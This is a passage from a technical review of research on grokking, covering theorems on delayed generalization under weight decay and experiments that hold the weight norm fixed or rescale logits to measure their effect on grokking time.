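The theorem describes the solutions before and after this time in terms of margins. The margin of a linear classifier is the distance between its boundary and the nearest training example, and the maximum-margin classifier makes that distance as large as possible. Finding it is equivalent to finding the smallest-norm weight vector h that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The similar problem for a network is to find the smallest-norm θ for which y·f(θ; x) ≥ 1 on every training example, where y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other.

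Lyu and colleagues assume that:

- the network is homogeneous, and its output is a smooth function of its weights;
- its initial output is zero for every input;
- λ shrinks like some power of 1/α as α grows;
- training follows gradient flow, the continuous path that gradient descent approaches as its steps become tiny, on the loss plus λ/2 times the squared norm;
- a linear classifier can separate the two classes of training examples using the fixed features.

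The loss is e^(−y·f), a stand-in for cross-entropy that behaves the same way when the outputs are large. Choose any c between 0 and 1, however small. As α goes to infinity, two things hold:

- At time (1 − c)(1/λ) ln α, the network classifies inputs exactly as the maximum-margin kernel classifier does.
- At some time between (1/λ) ln α and (1 + c)(1/λ) ln α, the direction of the weights approaches that of a KKT point of the network's own shortest-weights problem.

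A KKT (Karush-Kuhn-Tucker) point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum. The true minimum normally satisfies them too, but so can other points, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the network finds the solution with the smallest norm. In a parallel theorem for squared error, the network moves from the smallest-norm kernel solution to a KKT point of the problem of minimizing the weight norm while fitting the targets exactly.

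Because c can be arbitrarily small, the switch takes up a vanishing share of the delay. Lyu and colleagues present this as the first quantitative explanation of why test accuracy rises suddenly rather than gradually. The result is probably weaker than it seems at realistic values of α. Weight decay acts on a time scale of 1/λ, so the weights likely need about that long to turn once the kernel phase ends. The delay is ln α times as long, which is only 4.6 times at α = 100.

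At α = 1, ln α is zero, so the theorem gives no information about the delay, although the modular addition network still groks. The theorem also doesn't apply to that network because ReLU is not smooth.

### A model that learns to ignore inputs

The diagonal linear network is simple enough to analyze in both phases. It multiplies each input number x_k by u_k² − v_k² and adds the results. All the u's and v's start at α, so the initial output is zero. Its fixed features are effectively the inputs themselves, so in the early phase it is an ordinary maximum-margin linear classifier.

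In the late phase, the model minimizes the sum of all the u² and v². The smallest values that give an input an overall weight of 0.5 are u² = 0.5 and v² = 0, which add 0.5 to the sum. The model therefore minimizes the sum of the absolute values of its overall weights, which usually sets many of them to exactly zero.

Suppose that the model has two inputs, that the true class depends only on the sign of the first, and that the only training example is (2, 1), in the positive class. In both phases the model fits this example, but it differs on a new input, (1, −3), which is also positive:

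| Phase | Overall weights | Output on (2, 1) | Output on (1, −3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 0.4 and 0.2 | 1 | −0.2 (wrong) |
| Late | 0.5 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 (right) |

With α = 10, the early solution needs only u₁ = 10.01 and v₁ = 9.99, a change of 0.1%.

The late solution is correct here because the true rule does not depend on the second input. If the true rule used the weights 0.4 and 0.2, the new input would belong to the negative class, and the late solution would misclassify it. Lyu and colleagues constructed a dataset of this kind, on which test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly 50% late in training.

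In their main experiment with this model, each example had 100,000 inputs, each +1 or −1, and three of them determined the class. By standard bounds, ignoring constants, the early kind of classifier needs about 300,000 examples and the late kind about 100. With 256 training examples and λ = 0.001, the model quickly fitted the training data but failed on the test data, and then its test accuracy jumped to 100%.

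They describe the initialization as large, with a norm of 128. Spread equally over 200,000 weights, that norm gives each weight a magnitude of 0.29, so α is below 1 and ln α is negative. The theorem keeps the model size fixed as α grows and leaves out constants that depend on that size. So (1/λ) ln α is a good guide to how the delay scales but a poor prediction of the delay in a particular network.

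In another example, a model fills in a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. It represents the table as UUᵀ − VVᵀ, where the matrices U and V start at 10 times the identity matrix. In the early phase, each entry and its mirror image depend on their own weights, so fitting one entry doesn't help predict the others, and the model fills the unseen entries with zeros. In the late phase, the pressure toward a small norm favors tables of low rank, in which a few rows determine all the rest. A multiplication table has rank 1, the lowest a nonzero table can have, because every row is a multiple of the same row. Gradient descent minimized the training loss in about 10 steps, but the test loss dropped only after about a million. At the settings used (η = 0.1, λ = 0.0001), the predicted time of (1/λ) ln α corresponds to about 230,000 steps, which is too low by a factor of about four.

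Lyu and colleagues also trained the modular addition network without weight decay. Earlier theorems show that homogeneous classifiers still move toward a KKT point of the same margin problem in this case, but extremely slowly. To follow the process, the researchers raised the learning rate as the loss fell. Test accuracy climbed gradually from about 0% to 100% as training time went from 10^100 to 10^10,000. With weight decay, the same network needed around 10^7 steps. In this setting, weight decay makes the rise in test accuracy abrupt and brings it within a practical training time.

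### Drifting along the set of solutions

The delay can occur without very large initial weights. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) keep the initial weights fixed and let only λ go to zero. They don't require the network to be homogeneous. They assume that the training loss is smooth, that training without weight decay would keep the weights bounded, that the solutions near the one it reaches form a smooth surface, and that the loss curves upward in every direction off that surface.

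They prove that the path then splits into two phases. Over any fixed stretch of time, the weights follow the path they would have taken without weight decay, which ends at a solution they write as Φ(θ₀). The second phase becomes visible when time is measured in units of 1/λ, so that τ = λt. In the limit the weights obey

dθ/dτ = −P(θ)θ, starting from Φ(θ₀)

Weight decay pulls the weights toward zero, a pull of −θ. P(θ) keeps only the part of this pull that runs along the surface of solutions, because the gradient of the loss cancels the part that points off it. The weights therefore follow steepest descent on the norm within the surface.

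The smallest example is a two-weight version of the three-weight model in *The Geometry of Grokking*, trained on the single example 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit the example, so the surface is a line. From a start at (−1, 1), the fast phase takes the model to (0, 2). The limiting equation then gives weights of 1 − e^(−τ) and 1 + e^(−τ). The test loss is again the squared distance from the correct weights, here (1, 1):

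| τ | Weights | Norm | Test loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 and 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 and 1.61 | 1.65 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.63 and 1.37 | 1.51 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.86 and 1.14 | 1.43 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.98 and 1.02 | 1.41 | 0.0007 |

At λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.01, reaching τ = 1 takes 10,000 steps. The norm levels off at the smallest value that fits the data, whereas in the simple formula it decays toward zero.

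In a less trivial test, Boursier and colleagues trained a model to recover a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 from half of its entries. The model was a product of two matrices with 10 columns each, starting from random values with variance 1, and λ was 0.001. The training loss was close to zero by about t = 1, but the test loss stayed high. At that point the model's matrix had far more than three substantial singular values (which measure how strongly each independent component contributes). From about t = 100 all but three shrank toward zero, and by about t = 10,000 the model had recovered the true matrix. The norm fell over the same period.

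A ReLU network with 100 hidden units, trained on 10 points from a curve with a few kinks, behaved similarly. It fitted the points almost immediately, but with a poor curve. By about t = 100,000 it had moved to a smoother curve with a lower norm and a much lower test loss. The theorem doesn't cover this network because ReLU isn't smooth, so the result is encouraging but doesn't test the proof.

The theorem also does not cover classification when the network can separate the classes perfectly, as it can in most runs on modular addition. Without weight decay, the weights of such a network grow forever under cross-entropy, so there is no endpoint from which the drift could begin.

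### Circles from norm minimization alone

The limiting equation relies on the loss gradient barely moving the weights along the surface where training loss is zero. *The Geometry of Grokking* shows that, under squared error and near this surface, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and any direction along the surface is at most a constant times the distance to it. Gradient descent on the loss therefore moves nearby weights almost straight back to the surface, and weight decay moves them along it.

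In small ReLU networks trained on modular addition, the updates aligned most closely with the norm-minimizing direction while the networks were generalizing, so the theory seems to describe this transition better than the rest of training.

The paper also uses the idea to simulate how the embedding changes. Suppose that the second layer adjusts so quickly that it is always the smallest one that fits the training data. The embedding E then moves to reduce

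‖E‖² + ‖W(E)‖²

where W(E) is that smallest second layer. This is the idea behind Liu and colleagues' messiness map in exact form.

The simulation used addition modulo 37 with 512 hidden units and 70% of the pairs. The training loss was zero at every step by construction. Test accuracy was no better than chance for the first 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. The embedding ended up as equally sized circles in perpendicular planes. Liu and colleagues' toy model did not explain why a network would find circles. In this simulation, the codes could change in any direction, and reducing the norm was enough to produce the circles.

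### No shell, and no promise about test data

These results support the claim that a slow decrease in weight norm can delay generalization, provided that the solution with the smaller norm also generalizes better.

These results don't support a universal shell of weight norms where networks generalize. In the two-weight model, the test loss equals the squared norm minus 2, so it falls steadily with the norm, and no threshold separates memorizing from generalizing. The drift ends at the smallest norm that still fits the training data, and that norm depends on the data. If the single training example were 1 + 1 = 4, the smallest solution would be (2, 2), with twice the norm.

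The theorems also don't imply that the smallest solution generalizes. Boursier and colleagues state that their result is purely about optimization and doesn't by itself imply any improvement in test loss. For that, they rely on the observation that networks with smaller norms often generalize better. Whether this holds depends on the task, as the two versions of the (2, 1) example show.

The theorems also concern gradient flow with λ close to zero, whereas many grokking runs use AdamW with λ = 1. AdamW's rescaled steps don't follow the gradient, so the cancellation that keeps the weights on the surface may not work in the same way.

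### Why the delay depends on ηλ

The drift theorems describe the weights but don't explain which features form or why some runs with strong weight decay never generalize. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) addresses both questions for homogeneous networks trained with squared error. Its analysis starts from the error that remains at 100% training accuracy because weight decay keeps shrinking the network's outputs below their targets.

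Picture the network's outputs on all its training examples as a sum of fixed patterns. The neural tangent kernel gives each pattern a strength, Λ, which measures how easily a change in the weights can alter the outputs in that pattern. While the kernel stays fixed, the share of a pattern that the network fails to learn settles at

Lλ′ / (Λ + Lλ′)

where L is the number of layers and λ′ is the weight decay rescaled for the way the loss averages over examples. In their network for addition modulo 97, Lλ′ was about 5.8. A pattern with strength 100 would keep about 5% of its error, while a pattern with strength 5.8 would keep half. The patterns that the initial features represent poorly therefore keep the most error.

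This leftover error goes on changing the kernel. For a two-layer ReLU network without biases, Pracher and colleagues follow a single pattern that matters for the task and derive

dΛ/dt = 2λ′ × (ay / (Λ + 2λ′) − Λ)

Here y is the size of the pattern in the correct answers, and a measures how much the leftover error strengthens the pattern. They assume that a is positive and roughly constant and that other patterns don't interfere. The first term in the bracket strengthens the pattern, and the second, which comes from weight decay, weakens it. Test accuracy rises when Λ is large enough to make the predictions on unseen pairs correct. If many pairs become correct at similar values of Λ, a smooth increase in Λ produces a sudden rise in accuracy.

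Weight decay multiplies the whole right-hand side, so when it is weak, the pattern's growth per unit of training time is proportional to λ. Each optimizer step covers a time proportional to η, so the number of steps to generalization is proportional to 1/(ηλ). This derivation does not use a critical norm.

Λ also has a ceiling of √(λ′² + ay) − λ′, which falls as weight decay increases. If ay is 100, the ceiling is 9.9 at λ′ = 0.1 but only 2.4 at λ′ = 20. A network that needs a strength of 6 to generalize would never do so in the second case, and it would take very long if weight decay were just low enough for the ceiling to exceed 6. This might explain why the three successful runs at λ = 2 in the norm-separation experiments generalized so late, although the theory doesn't strictly apply to them because they used AdamW.

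Pracher and colleagues tested the predictions by training 7,560 two-layer networks on addition modulo 23 for 24,000 steps each, one for each combination of 84 learning rates and 90 values of λ. Among the networks that grokked, the step at which test accuracy first reached 10% was proportional to 1/(ηλ). In a second grid of 1,890 small transformers, the step at which test accuracy reached 80% scaled the same way, even though transformers aren't homogeneous. The median transformer took 0.92/(ηλ) steps, long enough for weight decay alone to shrink the weights to about 40% of their initial size.

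The theory's curve for the boundary between memorizing and grokking fits less convincingly. Its constants come from fitting that same boundary, and the fitted values imply that Λ grows by only 0.03% between memorization and generalization. Pracher and colleagues therefore treat these values as effective values rather than measurements of the kernel. The fit tests the shape of the boundary but not the amount of feature learning the theory requires.

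The 1/(ηλ) scaling also can't settle whether the features matter because, as they point out, linear models with fixed features show it too. That evidence has to come from changing the features. They trained 40 pairs of networks on addition modulo 97, with the same data and initial weights within each pair. For the first 3,000 steps, one network in each pair had an extra penalty that pushed its kernel toward that of a teacher network trained on the same task. After that, both trained identically. On average, the networks that had received the penalty reached 50% test accuracy at about step 13,500, compared with step 20,200 for the others. The difference must come from the weights each network had at step 3,000. The penalty could have changed more than the kernel's alignment with the task, including the weight norm, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

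## Measuring the norm at generalization and holding it fixed

The theorems do not establish whether a network generalizes when its norm reaches a particular value. To test this, some researchers record the norm at which freely trained networks generalize, and others hold the norm at a chosen value during training.

### Norms recorded in free runs

Manir and Rupa trained six networks on addition modulo 97, once each, and recorded the root-mean-square weight every 2,000 steps. In every run this value fell quickly and then leveled off, and the network generalized near the bottom of the fall. For the five networks that were 512 units wide, the value at generalization averaged 0.0219, with a standard deviation of 0.0032. They conclude that there is a threshold, and that it depends on the network's width but not on its architecture, activation function or optimizer.

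The last column below converts their figures to total norms, using the approximate number of weights and biases in each network. GELU is a smoothed version of ReLU.

| Network | λ | Delay (steps) | Root-mean-square weight | Approximate norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 layers, width 256, GELU | 0.002 | 32,000 | 0.0695 | 30 |
| 4 layers, width 512, GELU | 0.0005 | 54,000 | 0.0236 | 25 |
| 4 layers, width 512, GELU | 0.001 | 26,000 | 0.0225 | 24 |
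| 4 layers, width 512, ReLU | 0.0005 | 180,000 | 0.0219 | 23 |
| Transformer, width 512 | 1 | 58,000 | 0.0254 | 46 |
| Transformer, width 512 | 5 | 12,000 | 0.0160 | 29 |

Whether these networks share a threshold depends on the measure. The narrow network's root-mean-square weight is three times that of the others, but its total norm is close to that of the other simple networks. In total norm, the transformer at λ = 1 is the outlier. The transformer's norm at generalization also fell by 37% when λ rose from 1 to 5, so it depends on weight decay too.

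Manir and Rupa emphasize the comparison between ReLU and GELU most. The two networks generalized at nearly the same norm (0.0219 and 0.0225), although ReLU took 6.9 times as long. But those two runs used different weight decay. With the same weight decay, the GELU network generalized at 0.0236 and ReLU took 3.3 times as long.

The two values are still close, but that may only be because the norm had leveled off where weight decay and the gradient balance. A network whose norm has leveled off will have roughly the same norm whether it generalizes after 54,000 steps or 180,000.

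Truong and colleagues measured the norm more carefully in their study of the grokking timescale, using 12 to 16 random seeds per setting. They trained a network with an embedding, one hidden layer of GELU units and an output layer on modular addition. For p = 59, the norm at generalization stayed between 54.8 and 56.4, a spread of 1–2%, as they varied the share of the addition table used for training from 30% to 65%. At λ = 3, the norm was about 49 across a tenfold range of learning rates, while the grokking time changed sevenfold. Redefining generalization as 80% or 95% test accuracy instead of 90% moved the norm by less than 2%.

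The norm shifted with weight decay, from 49 at λ = 3 to 55 at λ = 1 and 63 at λ = 0.3. It also grew with the size of the problem, from 42 at p = 29 to 67 at p = 97, or about as p^0.38. So the critical norm, w_c, is reproducible for a given network, task and weight decay, but it is not universal.

In these networks, too, the norm was probably changing slowly when they generalized. In Truong's later runs with the same design, a freely trained network with p = 59 generalized about 5,000 steps into training. Weight decay alone would have shrunk its norm by a factor of about 70 over the last 4,200 of those steps. To end at 55, the norm would have had to start that period near 3,700, but the initialization Truong describes gives a starting norm of about 20. The gradient must therefore have held the norm up for most of the delay.

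The starting norm of 20 also fits poorly with the idea that standard initial weights are too large for modular addition. In this network, the norm overshot during memorization and ended well above its initial value, whereas in the transformer that Liu and colleagues trained, it ended below its initial value.

Kataria looked for a relative threshold instead of an absolute one, and conjectures that networks generalize when the norm falls to between 0.3 and 0.5 times its value at memorization. The middle half of his runs spans 0.31 to 0.54, so about half of the runs fall outside that range or near its edge.

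His finding that how fast the norm falls predicts the grokking time, while the norm at memorization does not, is also tentative. He gives no correlation coefficient for the speed, and his appendix lists it among predictions still to be tested. He reports a correlation of 0.06 for the norm at memorization, but with 14 runs the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6.

### Holding the norm constant

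Training runs in which the norm is free to change can't show whether it matters, because the norm, the features and the test accuracy all change together. Another approach is to hold the norm fixed and measure how the delay in generalization changes.

Liu and colleagues did this first, in the run that almost eliminated their transformer's delay on modular addition. But they changed two things at once, shrinking the initial weights to 0.8 times their usual size and then holding the norm fixed. They report only one value of the held norm, so we can't tell from this run how the delay depends on it.

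Truong and colleagues turned the same rescaling into a controlled experiment. They first trained networks without constraining the norm to measure w_c, which was 54.6 for p = 59 with 40% of the table for training and λ = 1. They then trained new networks and, from a fixed step onward, multiplied all the weights by a single factor after every optimizer step to keep the norm at ρ times w_c. Each clamped network had the same initial weights and training pairs as its control, and followed the same path until the clamp began. They didn't reset Adam's record of past gradients.

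The clamp also cancels weight decay, because the rescaling undoes the uniform shrinkage at every step, leaving only a change of about 0.1% in the size of the gradient step. If a clamped network generalizes, it therefore does so without effective weight decay or a fall in the norm.

These are the median grokking times over 16 seeds, for four held norms and four learning rates:

| ρ | Held norm | η = 0.001 | η = 0.002 | η = 0.004 | η = 0.008 |
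| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

The networks generalized at every norm tried, though not always within the limit of 30,000 steps. At ρ = 1.30, two to four of the 16 seeds had not generalized by then at two of the learning rates. Every seed generalized when Truong and colleagues repeated that norm with a limit of 160,000 steps. They had earlier concluded, from runs limited to 20,000 steps, that a high norm prevents grokking.

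At η = 0.001, raising the norm by about half made the grokking time 19 times as long. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened it by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, depending on the row. In free training the delay is roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ), so the same increase should shorten it about eightfold. The weaker effect makes sense if the 1/(ηλ) scaling comes mostly from weight decay, which the clamp removes.

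### The exponential fit and its limits

Truong and colleagues fitted the times with an exponential:

grokking time at ρ ≈ grokking time at ρ = 1 × e^(k(ρ − 1)), with k ≈ 7.5

Increasing the norm by a tenth of its critical value roughly doubles the time. Starting from the measured 4,077 steps at ρ = 1, the formula gives 1,320 steps at ρ = 0.85 and 12,600 at ρ = 1.15, close to the measurements. At ρ = 1.30 it gives 38,700, well above the measured 27,925. A finer sweep of ten values of ρ gave k = 7.64, and the exponential held for ρ up to 1.25.

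The exponential describes how long a network takes to generalize when its norm is held fixed. The logarithmic law for free training instead gives the time weight decay needs to shrink the norm. Truong and colleagues fitted the exponential over a narrow range of norms and don't derive it from a theory.

They repeated the clamp for p = 31, 41, 53, 59 and 71, and found that one value of k fits the four larger problems almost as well as a separate value for each. The separate values were 7.92, 7.56, 7.42 and 7.07, and they attribute this steady fall with p to noise. But k keeps falling over the wider range of p in Truong's second paper. Multiplying the slopes he reports by the critical norms gives k of about 8.7 at p = 43, 7.6 at p = 59, 7.1 at p = 67, 6.2 at p = 97 and 6.1 at p = 113. The exponential form seems to hold across problem sizes, but with an exponent that probably changes with p.

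The fit failed at the smallest size, p = 31. With the norm held at ρ = 0.85, the network memorized its training data, but its test accuracy rose only slowly and it didn't generalize before the run ended. A lower norm therefore doesn't always speed up generalization. Truong and colleagues suggest that the solution needs some minimum norm, and they left p = 31 out of the fit.

At high norms the times grow more slowly than the exponential. For p = 41 at ρ = 1.30, the network generalized after about 39,000 steps, against a predicted 100,000. Truong and colleagues call this saturation, but it may be partly a product of rounding. Truong later repeated two of the runs for p = 59 with numbers stored to about 16 significant digits instead of the usual seven:

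- At ρ = 1.15 the two versions agreed, at about 12,200 and 12,800 steps.
- At ρ = 1.25 the ordinary run generalized at about 25,400 steps, while the more precise run still hadn't by step 60,000.

In the ordinary run at ρ = 1.25, the softmax had rounded the correct answer's probability to exactly 1 on 31% of training examples. Prieto and colleagues found the same rounding problem on MNIST, where it stopped learning, but here it apparently made generalization happen earlier. Truong excludes the affected run from his fit. If the more precise run is closer to the truth, the delay at high norms is longer than the exponential predicts, and the last points of the finer sweep are unreliable. There is only one such comparison at high ρ, so it is too early to say what the curve looks like there.

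Transformers without layer normalization were even more sensitive. Their critical norm was about 37, and Truong and colleagues found median grokking times of 718, 6,608, 73,966 and 99,920 steps at ρ = 0.85, 1.00, 1.15 and 1.20. The first three points give k ≈ 15, about twice the value for the simpler network, though three points are very few for establishing the shape of a curve. (With layer normalization, clamping any one group of weights had only a weak effect.)

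### The norm or the rescaling?

The runs at ρ = 1 had their weights multiplied by a correction factor thousands of times, yet they generalized at about the same time as networks trained without rescaling. This suggests that the rescaling does not by itself slow learning.

Truong tested the point more directly by starting several runs from one saved network. He trained a network freely for 800 steps, by which time it had memorized its data, and recorded its norm, N₀. He then continued from that exact state in four ways, with 12 seeds for each problem size:

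| Continuation after step 800 | Further steps to generalize, p = 59 | Further steps to generalize, p = 97 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norm held at N₀/1.15 | 1,525 | 1,338 |
| No clamp | 4,225 | 1,950 |
| Norm held at N₀ | 7,200 | 6,600 |
| Norm held at 1.15 × N₀ | 24,162 | 21,600 |

For every seed, the networks held at a fixed norm generalized in order of their norm, smallest first. Holding the norm 15% higher made the wait for generalization 3.3 to 3.4 times as long. Both networks were rescaled in the same way, so the value of the norm matters, not just the rescaling. The free network generalized sooner than the one held at N₀ because its norm could fall, which it did by a factor of more than three at p = 97. A falling norm therefore speeds generalization considerably but isn't necessary for it.

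Networks with the same total norm can still differ about twofold in grokking time. In another experiment, Truong held the total at w_c and moved some of it between the embedding and the output layer. For p = 59, grokking took about 4,000 steps with the usual division, 2,975 with much more of the norm in the embedding, and 1,825 with much more in the output layer, though three of the 12 seeds in that last group failed to generalize.

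### Brief changes wash out

Pushing the norm below a threshold once does not seem to be enough to make a network grok much sooner. Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights a single time after memorization, to between 0.70 and 1.30 times w_c, and then let the network train freely. The median grokking time varied by a factor of only 1.2 and stayed within about 15% of the control. Holding the norm fixed at values in a narrower range, 0.90 to 1.15 times w_c, changed it by a factor of 7.3. Shrinking only the embedding, the hidden layer or the output layer once, to 0.8 times its size, changed the time by no more than about 3%.

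Raising the norm is a weak test of the threshold. At η = 0.001 and λ = 1, weight decay undoes a 30% increase in about 260 steps, so even the simple decay formula predicts a small effect. Lowering the norm is a better test, because a network pushed to 0.7 times its critical norm is already below the supposed threshold. That network's norm climbed back, and it generalized at about the usual time rather than early.

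A low starting norm likewise had no lasting effect. Of the two changes Liu and colleagues made to their transformer, holding the norm down probably removed the delay, and the smaller starting norm alone would have had little effect, at least if their transformer behaves like this simpler network.

### Is a low norm just strong regularization?

Weight decay both lowers the norm and speeds generalization, so clamping the norm at a low value may have no effect beyond that of stronger decay. Truong and colleagues checked this by training unclamped networks with weight decay λ = 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 and plotting the norm at generalization against the grokking time. Networks clamped below the critical norm w_c fell on the same curve. The researchers accept that the speed-up below w_c can't be distinguished from the effect of stronger regularization and don't claim it as a separate result.

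They do claim the slowdown above w_c, arguing that no free run reaches the norms of 63 to 71 where their clamped networks were slow. Their own measurements cast doubt on this, since free networks at λ = 0.3 generalize at a norm of 63, the norm held at ρ = 1.15. If the grokking time is roughly proportional to 1/λ, those networks take about 3.3 times as long as networks at λ = 1, which matches the 3.3-fold slowdown from holding the norm at ρ = 1.15. Weaker weight decay may therefore reproduce the slowdown just as stronger decay reproduces the speed-up. Extending the comparison below λ = 1 would test this.

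In sparse parity, the input is a string of bits and the answer is the product of a few of them, which the network must identify. On this task, the clamped networks fell on the weight-decay curve in both directions. The norm at generalization again changed little with the learning rate, by about 3% over a fourfold range, but unlike in modular addition, it changed with the amount of training data.

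### When a network generalizes, not whether

In modular addition, then, the norm strongly affects when a network generalizes, but no single value is required. The critical norm is better understood as the norm a network happens to have when it generalizes. A network can progress toward the general solution at any norm in the tested range, but it does so faster at lower norms. Networks whose norm is not held fixed spend a long time near one norm, so most of them generalize there. Under other conditions they can generalize at other norms, and in *When Data Falls Short* they generalize while the norm is still growing.

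This also makes sense of a result that seemed to show the opposite. In their work on first-passage prediction, Truong and colleagues froze the norm at memorization, and none of the three runs generalized. Based on the values they measured at their reference setting, the frozen norm would have been about 2.2 times the threshold norm. The delay at that ratio is probably far longer than they could have run the experiment, so those failures don't show that the norm has to fall.

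The clamp experiments cover ratios only up to 1.30, and some higher norm may prevent generalization altogether. Truong and colleagues leave this question open.

### Independent evidence

Both clamp studies are preprints, with many seeds, careful controls and public code. Truong led one and wrote the other alone, and the two share a design, so the second can't count as a replication of the first. Their networks had around 100,000 weights, and nearly all were trained on modular addition.

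The closest tests by other groups hold a slightly different quantity fixed. Clauw and colleagues trained a ReLU network at a constant norm, and their result supports the finding that a falling norm isn't necessary. However, they tried too few values of the norm to check the exponential.

In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) ran a larger set of experiments on transformers without layer normalization. Their main comparison, on addition modulo 113, tested every combination of four choices: whether to rescale each hidden vector (the list of numbers a transformer passes from one stage to the next) to length 1, whether to fix the length of each row of output weights, whether to multiply the logits by 10, and whether to use weight decay. Each of the 16 combinations had ten runs of up to 50,000 steps.

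With weight decay, networks with hidden vectors of fixed length generalized after 660 to 4,500 steps on average, and the others took 8 to 37 times as long. In the slowest combination, only two of the ten runs generalized, so its average covers those two. Without weight decay, networks generalized only when both the hidden vectors and the output weights had fixed lengths. In that case, 19 of 20 runs generalized, taking at most about 1,240 steps on average.

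Like the clamp, these runs show that a network can generalize without weight decay once something else limits its scale. But the total weight norm could still change freely, so they provide little evidence of how the delay depends on it. Hampton and colleagues also note that fixing the hidden vectors changes the size of the network's outputs, and that their comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes.

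## What the norm acts through: output size, step size and normalization layers

A clamp sets the weight norm by multiplying all the weights by one factor. This also changes the logits and the size of each optimizer step relative to the weights. The clamped networks have three weight matrices in a row, with GELU units that only roughly follow the scaling rule for ReLU networks. By that rule, raising the norm by 15% multiplies the logits by about 1.15³ ≈ 1.5. Adam's steps stay about the same size, so they become about 13% smaller relative to the weights. The longer grokking times at high norms could come from any of these changes.

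### Dividing the logits at a fixed norm

Truong varied the size of the logits separately from the weight norm by dividing every logit by a fixed temperature, T, before the loss. When the norm is clamped, raising T shrinks the logits that enter the softmax without changing the norm.

He clamped networks at 1.15 times the critical norm, tried five temperatures, and compared them with networks clamped at the critical norm itself with T = 1. He measured the logit scale after the division, at the step when the network generalized. The grokking times are medians over 12 seeds:

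| ρ | T | Logit scale, p = 59 | Grokking time, p = 59 | Logit scale, p = 97 | Grokking time, p = 97 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 1 | 23.9 | 3,675 | 31.7 | 1,775 |
| 1.15 | 1 | 34.3 | 12,600 | 43.0 | 6,050 |
| 1.15 | 1.15 | 29.5 | 9,100 | 38.8 | 4,200 |
| 1.15 | 1.3 | 26.5 | 6,825 | 35.1 | 3,050 |
| 1.15 | 1.5 | 23.1 | 4,700 | 31.5 | 2,188 |
| 1.15 | 1.7 | 20.9 | 3,450 | 29.1 | 1,762 |

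Raising the norm at T = 1 made grokking take 3.4 times as long at both problem sizes. Raising the temperature brought the time back down, and at T = 1.7 the high-norm networks generalized slightly sooner than the baseline.

For p = 59, the higher norm added about 8,900 steps. Interpolating between the rows for T = 1.3 and T = 1.5 gives a time of about 5,170 steps at the baseline logit scale of 23.9. Restoring the logit scale therefore removed about 7,400 of the 8,900 added steps, or 83%. For p = 97, it removed 89%. Truong concludes that, under cross-entropy, the norm affects the delay mostly through the logits.

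These shares slightly overstate the role of the logit scale. With the logit scale restored, the high-norm networks still took about 40% longer to grok than the baseline for p = 59 and 26% longer for p = 97. Since grokking time grows exponentially with the norm, it is arguably fairer to compare logarithms. This gives shares of about 0.72 and 0.81, so the logit scale still accounts for most of the effect.

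The higher temperature shortened the delay before generalization but not memorization, which took 175 steps at T = 1 and 200 at T = 1.7 for p = 59. So although dividing the logits also changes the size of the gradients, the temperature didn't simply make all training faster.

Truong then trained networks at every combination of four norms (ρ from 1.00 to 1.15) and three temperatures (T = 1, 1.3 and 1.7). At both problem sizes, the logit scale alone explained 97% of the variance in the logarithm of the grokking time. The norm alone explained about 41%, and adding it to the logit scale improved the fit by one or two percentage points. For p = 59, networks at ρ = 1.00 with T = 1.3 and networks at ρ = 1.10 with T = 1.7 both had a logit scale of 19.6, and they grokked after 2,125 and 2,475 steps.

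Truong points out that the 97% figure isn't enough by itself to establish causation, because he measured the logit scale at the moment of generalization, so it's partly a result of training. The temperature runs are better causal evidence because he chose T in advance.

### Squared error

Under squared error, the target fixes the size of the outputs, which leaves little room for a temperature effect. For p = 59, the logit scale stayed between 0.93 and 1.04 at every setting, while under cross-entropy it varied by a factor of about 1.6. Raising the norm by 15% still delayed grokking, but only by a factor of 1.9 for p = 59 and 1.7 for p = 97, about half the effect under cross-entropy.

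So the norm must also act through something other than the logit scale, but Truong doesn't identify what. The temperature did shorten grokking somewhat under squared error, but dividing the outputs by T is equivalent to multiplying the targets by T (and rescaling the loss), so it changes the problem the network has to solve. For p = 97, about two thirds of the temperature's effect was on memorization. The delay was short in that case anyway, since the baseline network memorized at step 600 and generalized at step 850.

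The cross-entropy result has limited bearing on Liu and colleagues' experiments, because their main MNIST and teacher-student runs used squared error.

### Cases the logit scale doesn't explain

Truong's own data include networks with the same logit scale but different grokking times. When he moved part of a fixed total norm into the output layer, the grokking time for p = 97 fell from 1,975 to 1,150 steps, while the logit scale stayed at about 32. He attributes the change to the resulting smaller embedding. These runs aren't part of the 97% fit, which covers only changes in the total norm and the temperature.

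Raising the temperature also shortened the delay in a transformer without layer normalization. At a high norm, raising T from 1 to 1.7 cut the grokking time from 16,112 to 3,462 steps. But the logit scale didn't track the grokking time. It was 208 in the baseline, which generalized after 1,238 steps, and 165 in the high-norm run that took 13 times as long. Raising T first lowered the logit scale and then raised it. Truong reports these runs as qualitative support and gives no recovery share. They show that something besides the norm controls the delay, but not that it is the logit scale as he measures it.

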